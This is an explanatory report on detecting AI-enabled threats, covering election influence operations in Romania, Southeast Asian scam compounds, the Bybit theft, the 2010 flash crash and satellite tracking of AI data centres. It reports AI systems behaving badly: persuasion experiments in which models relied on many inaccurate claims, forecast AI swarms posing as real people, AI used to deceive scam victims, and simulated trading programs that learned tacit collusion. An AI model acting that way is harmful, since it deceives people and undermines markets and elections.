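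Nobody has measured what share of influence operations depends on such equipment, but the price of fake accounts offers an indirect clue. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025 and summarised in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, researchers tracked these prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts, while prices for Facebook and Instagram accounts showed no link with elections.

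The researchers think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to seem local needs a local number, while a fake Facebook account can come from anywhere. The rise in prices suggests extra demand before elections but doesn't identify the buyers. The researchers also say that state operations are hard to detect because they often use their own closed systems.

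Some operations pay real people to post, so they don't need farms. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) described a Russia-linked network in Moldova that recruited people to post before a parliamentary election. The network used at least 173 TikTok accounts, 59 on Facebook and 16 on Instagram, and published 12,655 posts between July and September. Other operators take over existing accounts. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) found accounts that appeared to be hijacked in a campaign against Moldova's president.

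Even an operation with a physical base can look ordinary. EDMO (2025), a European network that studies disinformation, reported that Romanian police found 13 Moldovans in a hotel in Iași, phoning voters back home on behalf of a political party. The callers had laptops, headsets and a rented conference room.

SIM farms are therefore a chokepoint for people who want accounts in bulk, but not for everyone who wants to influence an election. Operators can use AI to write messages and keep hundreds of accounts in conversation, but they still need to obtain the accounts. Rules can make bulk accounts more expensive. Verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $0.10 in Britain. The Cambridge researchers attribute the difference to the price of SIM cards and to rules on photo identification. Britain has since legislated against SIM farms.

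### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. His videos had spread widely on TikTok, and he had declared a campaign budget of zero. On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the result. Two days later the government published declassified intelligence notes, and on 6 December the court annulled the election.

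The court found that Georgescu had benefited from undeclared money, unlabelled campaign material and favourable treatment on social media, according to Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025). The intelligence notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and a TikTok user who had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The investigative site VSquare reported that prosecutors later accused businessman Bogdan Peșchir of helping to finance a campaign in which more than 20,000 accounts produced 2.1 million supportive comments.

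In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said Russia had orchestrated the campaign, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). Radio Romania International's *Romania and the hybrid war* (2025) reports that prosecutors also found cyberattacks and attempts to disturb public order.

Critics thought the court had acted on too little evidence. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning", noting that four days earlier the same court had refused to annul the vote. Gabriel Elefteriu, of the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference. The Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, a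 member of the governing coalition, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. According to a February 2026 report by Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to his campaign.

The *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) by the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, sets out when a court may annul an election but does not judge the Romanian case. It says that judges need clearly established facts and genuine, objective doubt about the result, but not proof that the outcome changed, which would be too high a hurdle. Courts can often estimate the effect of lost or double-counted ballots, but nobody can count the votes that a video changed. The commission therefore wants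 judges to be especially open about their evidence and reasoning in such cases.

The public evidence of undeclared spending and artificial promotion in Romania's election campaign is considerably stronger than the evidence of Russian control, and neither shows how many votes changed. The evidence is mainly account records, comments and payments. Inspectors searching the country for unusual buildings or deliveries throughout the campaign would have learned little.

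AI's role in the campaign is even less clear. The court criticised the improper use of AI but did not identify any AI-made post or AI system that had affected the vote. Simple programs could already post comments in bulk, so the 2.1 million comments are not evidence of advanced AI. Romania voted again in May 2025 with Georgescu barred from running, and Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won.

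### Signs in the accounts and the money

Monitors look first for behaviour that independent people would be unlikely to produce, such as hundreds of accounts gaining followers at the same moment. During the 2025 campaign, EDMO found sudden jumps in followers, odd ratios of comments to likes, and comments in foreign languages. It saw clear signs of artificial promotion for three candidates, including Dan. Such signs suggest manipulation but do not show who is responsible. A candidate's staff, an overenthusiastic supporter or a rival hoping to embarrass the candidate could have paid for the promotion.

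The platforms can see when and where people opened the accounts and which devices they use, so they have better evidence than outsiders, who mostly see posts. Phone companies can look for unusual traffic, but GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, says messages from SIM farms look legitimate and are hard to distinguish from real customers' messages. An AI company may recognise an operation in its own logs, as Anthropic did with the hackers who used Claude, but not if the operators run a downloaded model.

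Payments can reveal an operation even when its posts look genuine. Platforms record who buys advertisements, and banks may have records of transfers to influencers. In Romania, one of the court's more concrete grounds was that a costly online campaign had a declared budget of zero. Investigators can also trace payments without deciding whether a political message is true.

### Labels and watermarks

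Other methods try to show where a picture, video or text came from. A *provenance label* is a signed record attached to a file that can state what device or program made the file and who edited it. Camera makers and software companies have agreed on a common format called C2PA. The signature shows whether someone has altered the record. However, many files have no label, and some websites remove it when a user uploads a picture, so a missing label proves nothing about where the file came from.

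A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself that software can detect. In one method for text, the AI model uses a secret key to divide possible words into two groups as it writes and slightly favours one of them. Ordinary text has about half its words in the favoured group. Suppose the model raises that share to 65%. In a passage of 200 words, the detector would then expect to find

200 × 0.65 = 130 favoured words

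Unmarked text would contain that many by chance only about once in 70,000 passages. A marked post of 20 words would be expected to contain 13, and unmarked posts of that length reach 13 about 13% of the time. A platform using this test on a million human posts of that length would wrongly flag about 130,000. Text watermarks therefore work much better for essays than for comments, and influence operations depend heavily on comments. Pictures and videos contain far more data in which to place a mark.

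A watermark also depends on the developer adding it, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers may be able to leave it out. Labels and watermarks can help honest publishers prove where their material came from, but they are less useful for exposing people who want to deceive.

### Rules in Europe

The European Union has the most extensive rules on these matters, spread over three laws.

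| | Main duties | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital Services Act** | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections, and give approved researchers access to data | In force; fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue |
| **Political advertising regulation** | Political advertisements must carry a label and say who paid; sponsors from outside the EU may not buy them in the three months before a vote | In full effect since October 2025 |
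| **AI Act, Article 50** | AI providers must mark output so that software can recognise it; people who publish deepfakes must disclose them | In effect since August 2026; providers of older systems had until 2 December to add the marks |

A deepfake is AI-made or altered content that falsely appears to show a real person, place or event. The AI Act's disclosure duty covers deepfakes, as well as some AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Someone posing as a Romanian voter is unlikely to disclose that a post is AI-made, so the duty to mark AI output is more useful against covert operations. The AI company adds the mark whether or not the user wants it.

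Regulators have started to use the Digital Services Act. In December 2024 the Commission opened a formal case against TikTok over its handling of the Romanian election. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU instead of complying with the EU's political advertising law, so monitors now have fewer official records of paid political messages to examine. Campaigns can still pay influencers.

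### AI advertisements in the American midterms

The United States has no comparable national rule on labels, and campaigns used AI openly in the November 2026 midterm elections. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, *Fortune* reported that month. More than 70% carried no disclosure of the AI use. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue.

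The count includes only videos that researchers recognised as AI-made, so it probably misses the most convincing ones. Nieman Lab reported in November that, by a separate count, campaigns and political groups had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. These sponsors mostly bought their advertising openly, so viewers could often learn who had paid, even when nobody told them the footage was artificial.

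### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, with almost 77,000 British adults. Participants talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people no model had tried to persuade. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little.

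The most persuasive setup moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. It did so by presenting many factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate. In a follow-up a month after some of the conversations, more than a third of the effect remained.

Opinions about candidates in a well-known race were harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

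Labeling messages as AI-written may not make them less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy, telling some that AI had written them, some that a person had, and some nothing. Most of those told that AI wrote the messages believed it, but the messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

These are large effects for political persuasion, and newer models may be better at it. But the participants had agreed to take part and gave the model their attention, which an unknown account on TikTok would have to earn. Changing a rating in a survey is also easier than changing a vote.

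In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warned that AI could persuade people through groups of accounts as well as in single conversations. These AI-run accounts would have lasting identities and memories, and could join online communities, adapt to replies and create a false impression that most people agree. Older fake networks could often be detected because they posted identical text, which these accounts would not do. The paper is a forecast by specialists and, unlike the experiments, does not measure an effect. It recommends continuous monitoring for statistically unlikely coordination and an international observatory to collect evidence.

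### Could influence alone cause a catastrophe?

There are good reasons to doubt that influence operations could cause a catastrophe by themselves. Eady and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of about 1,500 Americans with records of what they could have seen on Twitter during the 2016 election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from Russia's best-known influence operation, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. People also hear from friends, opponents and journalists, and a false belief can lead to deaths only if someone acts on it.

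The more serious worry is that deception could disable the response to another crisis. In 2003, leaders in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination because of a rumour that the vaccine caused infertility. The virus then spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of it. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. No conflict followed, but the two sides might have had less time to check the story during a real confrontation.

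Neither case needed AI or a network of fake accounts, so they show only that false stories can affect vaccination and nuclear diplomacy. An attacker who released a germ could try to produce the same distrust when health officials were asking people to stay at home or accept a new vaccine. Monitors would have to recognise the campaign within days, while frightened people were also spreading rumours they believed.

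### The danger to lawful speech

Governments that look for influence campaigns may end up policing political opinion. The Venice Commission notes that opponents often call a candidate's statements disinformation, although freedom of expression normally protects those statements. The Commission found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election. In August 2025, a US federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it restricted too much protected speech.

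Supporters of monitoring answer that investigators can focus on behaviour, such as hidden payments and fake identities, without judging what anyone says. That approach is better, but a careless system could still mistake lawful coordination for a fake network, for example when campaigners ask their members to post at the same hour. Independent audits and a right of appeal would help people whose accounts a platform wrongly removes.

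Requiring photo identification for SIM cards makes fake accounts more expensive, but it also gives the state or the phone company a record of who owns each number. A dissident or a journalist's source may need an anonymous phone for the same reason a propagandist does, to keep a government from identifying them.

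## Financial attacks: scam compounds, stolen cryptocurrency and market crashes

Fraudsters use many of the fake accounts that SIM farms make possible. In Southeast Asia, criminal gangs run *scam compounds*, guarded sites where hundreds or thousands of workers cheat people online. Recruiters lure many of these workers abroad with false job offers, and guards stop them from leaving. The UN drugs and crime office estimates that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*).

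Other financial attacks need much less in the way of physical resources. Thieves can steal cryptocurrency using only computers, because it is digital money that people can transfer without a bank. A stock market can crash and recover within half an hour.

### Compounds that satellites can see

Much of the evidence on Myanmar's compounds comes from analysts abroad who study satellite images. Ruser (2025), in *Scamland Myanmar*, found that the compounds along the Thai border had grown by an average of 13.5 acres a month since the military coup of 2021. Myanmar Witness' *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026) lists more than 137 suspected sites, most of them in Myanmar. The gangs hold workers by force, so the signs of a compound typically include high walls, watchtowers, guard posts and rows of dormitories. Some sites look like hotels or casinos, so analysts also rely on job advertisements and accounts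 from people who escaped.

In February 2025, Thailand cut off the electricity and internet connections it had been supplying across the border. The compounds switched to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, whose rooftop dishes made them even easier to recognise from above. *The Monthly Roundup*, from the Australian newsletter aspicts, published images taken two weeks later that showed more than 1,000 of these dishes at KK Park, one of the largest compounds. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that the charity International Justice Mission used phone data to find 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

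Construction at Myanmar's scam compounds continued in 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *Myanmar scam centres using Musk’s Starlink booming despite crackdown* (2025) describes dozens of buildings going up or being altered at KK Park between March and September. PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams* reports that the research group C4ADS found construction at 14 of 21 compounds that year, and that some had added solar panels.

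### What the raids and disconnections achieved

Myanmar's army raided KK Park in October 2025 and said it had seized 30 Starlink terminals. SpaceX disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam compounds the same week, according to eNCA's *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*. Starlink use fell across Myanmar as a result. Up to 14% of the country's internet users had connected through Starlink that summer, but Malay Mail (2025) reported a share below 7% by 10 November.

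Satellite internet is therefore a useful chokepoint, because the provider can disconnect a terminal without sending anyone into a war zone. But SpaceX reportedly missed some terminals at KK Park, and gangs can smuggle in new ones or use another provider. The company also can't switch off the whole region without cutting off the doctors, journalists and aid workers who depend on the service. The Stimson Center recommends that SpaceX work continuously with the groups that map the compounds instead of disconnecting terminals once.

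The raids on buildings achieved less. Myanmar Witness found from satellite images that much of KK Park's infrastructure was still intact, and workers said their bosses knew about the raid in advance. Several hundred people reportedly moved to a compound three kilometres away. In March 2026, Thai officials found internet cables running under the border river. Myanmar's military said in July that it had demolished 69 buildings around Shwe Kokko, another large compound, but residents dismissed this as political theatre, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*.

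Ruser explains that Myanmar's government is a poor partner for such raids because it depends on allied militias to hold territory, and those militias get part of their income from the compounds. The government's opponents made the most useful seizure. *Scam centres growing ‘exponentially’ despite Myanmar crackdown* (Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell, 2026) describes how fighters from the Karen ethnic minority captured a compound called Shunda Park, where about 3,000 people were working, and found thousands of phones, SIM cards and hard drives. Satellites could not show who ran the compound, but the FBI and Thai police examined the devices and interviewed former workers, which helped them build a case against two alleged managers. Police later arrested both in Thailand.

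Recruiters had meanwhile begun advertising jobs in Cambodia. In June 2026, South China Morning Post's *Cambodia’s ‘performative’ crackdowns fail to stop scam centres* (2026) reported that Amnesty International had identified 86 compounds operating there in April, up from 53 a year earlier. In August, Cambodia claimed complete victory. It said police had raided 624 sites since July 2025 and that it had deported 58,266 foreigners, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026).

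Part of that claim is credible. The charity Blue Dragon said that far fewer trafficked people were calling for help, and Cambodia had extradited two alleged leaders of the trade. But only a month before the announcement, a provincial governor said the border city of Poipet was not yet clear of scams, according to The Star's *Cambodia dismantles more than 200 scam operations but says Poipet remains uncleared* (2026). As of September, the government had not published a full list of the sites it raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026). Without that list, outsiders cannot check the sites against satellite images. The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported in October that police had arrested hardly any of the powerful people whom the United States had linked to the trade.

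The crackdowns have probably closed many large compounds and made the remaining business harder to see. A UN analyst said Cambodian operations had moved into villas, according to Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). Investigators describe temporary jungle camps in Myanmar with generators and satellite internet. Ruser points out that a scam centre needs only a rented hotel, computers, electricity, internet access and police who leave it alone.

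### How AI is changing the scams

UN investigators report that the gangs use AI to write convincing messages, change a caller's face or voice live, and translate so that one operation can target victims in many languages. Myanmar Witness found job advertisements for "AI models", people who serve as the visible face of a scam. An Indian man held in a compound that used AI had four days to make each victim fall in love, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026).

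These reports show that gangs use AI, but not how much it earns them. Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transfers, estimated in January 2026 that scam operations that paid AI vendors took in about 4.5 times as much as others. But large gangs can more easily afford AI tools, so AI may explain only part of the difference.

Gressel and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance scams and concluded that 87% of the work consists of routine conversation that AI could take over. They also ran a week-long test in which participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI model. Participants complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human operators'. The test was small and did not involve taking anyone's savings, but the result suggests that gangs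 could soon replace many of their workers with AI.

Replacing scam workers with AI would spare people from being trafficked, but it would also remove the signs that expose a compound. The walls, dormitories and watchtowers are there because of the workers. A gang that used AI for most conversations might need only a few people in an ordinary office.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in the largest known theft of its kind. They had tampered with an outside supplier's software, so staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. Five days later the FBI blamed North Korea, which has denied similar accusations before. Monitoring buildings or deliveries would not have revealed the attack in advance, and investigators have not shown that AI played any part.

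The thieves did leave a public record, because transfers of most cryptocurrencies appear on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that anyone can read. It identifies accounts by strings of characters called addresses but does not name their owners. Private analysts were following the stolen money within hours. The FBI published 51 addresses linked to the thieves and asked exchanges to block transactions with those addresses. Bybit offered rewards for help freezing the money.

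Tracing the stolen money was much easier than recovering it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said on 20 March that investigators could still trace about 89% of it. A month later they could trace 69% and had lost track of 28%. Companies had frozen less than 4%, or roughly $54 million.

A company can freeze stolen cryptocurrency only when the funds come under its control and it is willing to act. One exchange, eXch, initially refused Bybit's requests. German police shut it down at the end of April on suspicion of money laundering and seized €34 million in cryptocurrency, but by then the thieves had moved most of Bybit's money elsewhere.

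Bybit's customers kept their money because the company replaced the missing funds with loans and purchases within three days. The larger worry is how North Korea spends the proceeds. In 2024, a UN panel of experts said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, which reportedly helped to pay for nuclear and other weapons. Russia then vetoed the panel's renewal. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team, which estimates that North Korea stole at least another $2.8 billion between January 2024 and September 2025.

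### The rules for watching money

Governments require banks, exchanges and brokers to do much of the monitoring for them.

| Measure | What firms have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer identification** | Check who opens an account and who really owns it | The named owner may be acting for someone else |
| **Suspicious-transaction reports** | Tell the authorities about payments that do not fit the customer | Investigators receive more reports than they can follow up |
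| **"Travel rule" for cryptocurrency** | Send the payer's and recipient's details along with a transfer | Many countries enforce it poorly or have not adopted it |
| **Sanctions** | Freeze the property of listed people, companies and groups | Firms in other countries may ignore the list |
| **Order records** | Store every order to buy or sell shares | Regulators usually study them after the damage |

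The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, extended the travel rule to cryptocurrency firms in 2019. It cannot fine countries, but it publishes lists of those with serious failings, and banks treat customers in those countries with more suspicion. In its June 2025 review, the FATF counted 99 countries and territories that had passed travel rule laws or were working on them. Only 40 of the 138 it had assessed largely met its wider standard for cryptocurrency.

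Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities investigated only about a tenth of suspicious-transaction reports further. AI could help by finding patterns across many banks. In 2025, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements published Project Hertha, a test on simulated payments. Software that analysed payments across the whole system helped banks find 12% more criminal accounts than they found alone, and 26% more when the type of crime was new to them. These gains are useful, but real criminals would adapt.

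Tracing money can eventually lead to very large seizures. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds. They also asked a court to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth roughly $15 billion, which the government already controlled. The Treasury sanctioned 146 people and companies the same day. Prince Group denies wrongdoing. Chen is one of the two alleged leaders Cambodia later extradited.

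Such records are useful against thieves because stolen money remains valuable and its holder usually wants to spend it. Investigators can wait months for it to reach a company that will freeze it. But a market crash may do most of its damage within minutes, before anyone has worked out whose orders caused it.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had fallen about 9% since the previous day, more than half of that within minutes. Some shares briefly sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades because their prices were at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

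The two main market regulators published their reconstruction almost five months later. Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

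High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They soon began selling them, mostly to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading increased the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. Meanwhile, many firms' automatic systems stopped trading shares because the price movements looked abnormal, which left few buyers.

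At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices.

Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the crash. The exchange that ran the futures market objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by competing for the few remaining buyers.

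In 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of contributing to the 2010 flash crash with deceptive orders. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation, but his plea did not prove that he had caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) found that his orders were unlikely to have caused it and pointed instead to a large sale in an already fragile market. Regulators had detailed trading data but took five years to accuse Sarao, and his role is still in doubt.

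### Automatic brakes

In 2010 the United States already had rules for halting the whole market, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger them. Under current rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Each share also has a price band based on its average price over the past five minutes. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for at least five minutes.

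These brakes work without anyone knowing who is selling or why, so they can act in time. They stopped the whole American market four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and gave traders time to think. They can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, because investors rushed to sell before a halt took effect.

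Other safeguards block a bad order before it reaches the market. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million for lacking controls that would have blocked the whole order.

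The crash also led the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require a single database of orders in American shares and options. Firms finished building it only in 2024. The database should make it faster to reconstruct the next crash, but it cannot stop a sale that takes seconds.

### Would AI traders move together?

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple instructions. Newer AI systems can read news, form a strategy and change it as they learn. Central banks worry that many firms will rely on the same few models and so try to sell the same assets at the same time.

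A simple calculation shows why similar behaviour matters. Suppose N traders each place an order of typical size s, buying or selling at random, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The typical size of their combined order is

s × √(N[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

With 1,000 traders and typical orders of $1 million, independent decisions largely cancel out and leave a combined order of about $32 million. If the correlation between any two traders' orders (ρ) is 0.1, the combined order is about $318 million, ten times as large. This can happen without any agreement among the traders if their models react to news in slightly similar ways.

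The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries, named this kind of correlation as a danger in November 2024, along with dependence on a few AI suppliers, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely, without anyone intending this. In January 2026, a committee of the British Parliament criticised the Bank and other authorities for a wait-and-see approach and called for stress tests built around AI.

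The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models repeat a classic trading experiment. The models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own information, which would make bubbles less likely. But by telling the models to maximise profit, the researchers could get them to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable.

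*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which self-learning trading programs learned to avoid competing with one another. They made higher profits than a competitive market would allow, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. This is a problem for laws against manipulation, which often require proof of intent or an agreement, because an investigator could have a record of every order and still find no message planning the collusion.

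Both experiments used simplified markets, so neither shows how likely a crash is. They do show that the designer's choice of goal can matter as much as the model. Regulators would learn more by testing trading systems together before a crisis than by inspecting each firm's system alone.

### Which of these could become a catastrophe

Online scams are very serious crimes that ruin lives and sustain forced labour on a huge scale, but their losses fall on many separate victims, and the wider economy continues to work. Cryptocurrency theft is also a serious crime that leaves the wider economy working, but North Korea's thefts may help pay for weapons that could kill millions. North Korea had nuclear weapons long before the Bybit theft, so nobody outside the country can say how much difference the money makes.

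A sudden fall in share prices is usually not a catastrophe either. In the crash of 6 May 2010, prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. The danger is greater when falling prices force indebted investors to sell. In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to sell them as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England ended the spiral by promising to buy bonds, and it bought £19.3 billion of them.

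Banks can also fail quickly. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and they had asked for another $100 billion by the time regulators closed it the next day. The bank had real losses, and the run happened without AI. A convincing false story about a healthy bank, or a flaw in the cryptography that protects payments, might cause a similar rush at several banks at once. If payments stopped for weeks, people could struggle to buy food and medicine, and the harm could become catastrophic.

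That outcome would require several safeguards to fail together. Governments insure deposits, central banks can lend to a sound bank that has run out of cash, and regulators can close a market or a failing bank while they work out what to do. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US government guaranteed all its deposits within three days and offered emergency loans to other banks.

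## AI chips and data centres: the physical side of digital threats

Hackers, propagandists and fraudsters may need little more than a laptop, but they rarely build the AI models they use. The companies that train the most capable models need huge data centres full of specialised chips, and these data centres produce many physical signs. If monitors could track the chips, they might get some warning of a dangerous model before anyone used it in an attack.

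### What it takes to train a leading model

Training a model takes a vast number of calculations, which gradually adjust the model's weights. Researchers measure this work in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses special risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Ordinary processors would take far too long, so companies use thousands of AI chips linked by networks fast enough for them to work as one computer. Analysts usually measure these groups against the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. One H100 uses up to 700 watts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs a great deal of cooling and as much electricity as a small city.

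Very few companies can make the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the supply chain:

- Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.
- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.
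- Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that the chips need.

This is a much narrower chokepoint than DNA synthesis, which has 700 or more suppliers. China is building its own chip industry, led by Huawei, but a shortage of fast memory is holding it back. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

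### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans, then calculate

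power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. For a Google building in Omaha, the cooling estimate of 210.5 megawatts almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. Most estimates are rougher, and about 80% fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks construction of a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. By September, 121 cooling units stood outside, enough for about 200 megawatts, and the first large group of chips seems to have started running in October. By June 2026, the site had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100 chips, at a cost of about $35.8 billion.

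Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked it second in November, behind a 1,037-megawatt site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Both figures exceed the average power use of the city of San Diego, which is about 800 megawatts.

Anyone who buys satellite images can watch a leading data centre being built. The warning is fairly short, though, because a data centre in Memphis began computing less than eight months after the land was cleared.

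The same methods work in China, but the results are less certain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The previous estimates were 184 megawatts and 89,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

Some sites are also easy to misjudge. Epoch AI's analysts once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in smaller data centres, which are harder to find.

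### What a visible building does not show

Unlike uranium enrichment, computing leaves no dust for inspectors to test. A chip used to train a model to break into computers is physically the same as one used to forecast the weather, so an inspector could walk through every room of the Colossus 2 data centre without learning whether its owner had broken a rule. To find out, the inspector would need logs of what the chips had run, which the operator may not have kept.

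Even a data centre's users can be hard to identify. Colossus 2 is publicly known to serve Anthropic and the programming company Cursor as well as its owner, but Epoch AI says that such arrangements are often secret and that outsiders may not know what share of a site each customer uses.

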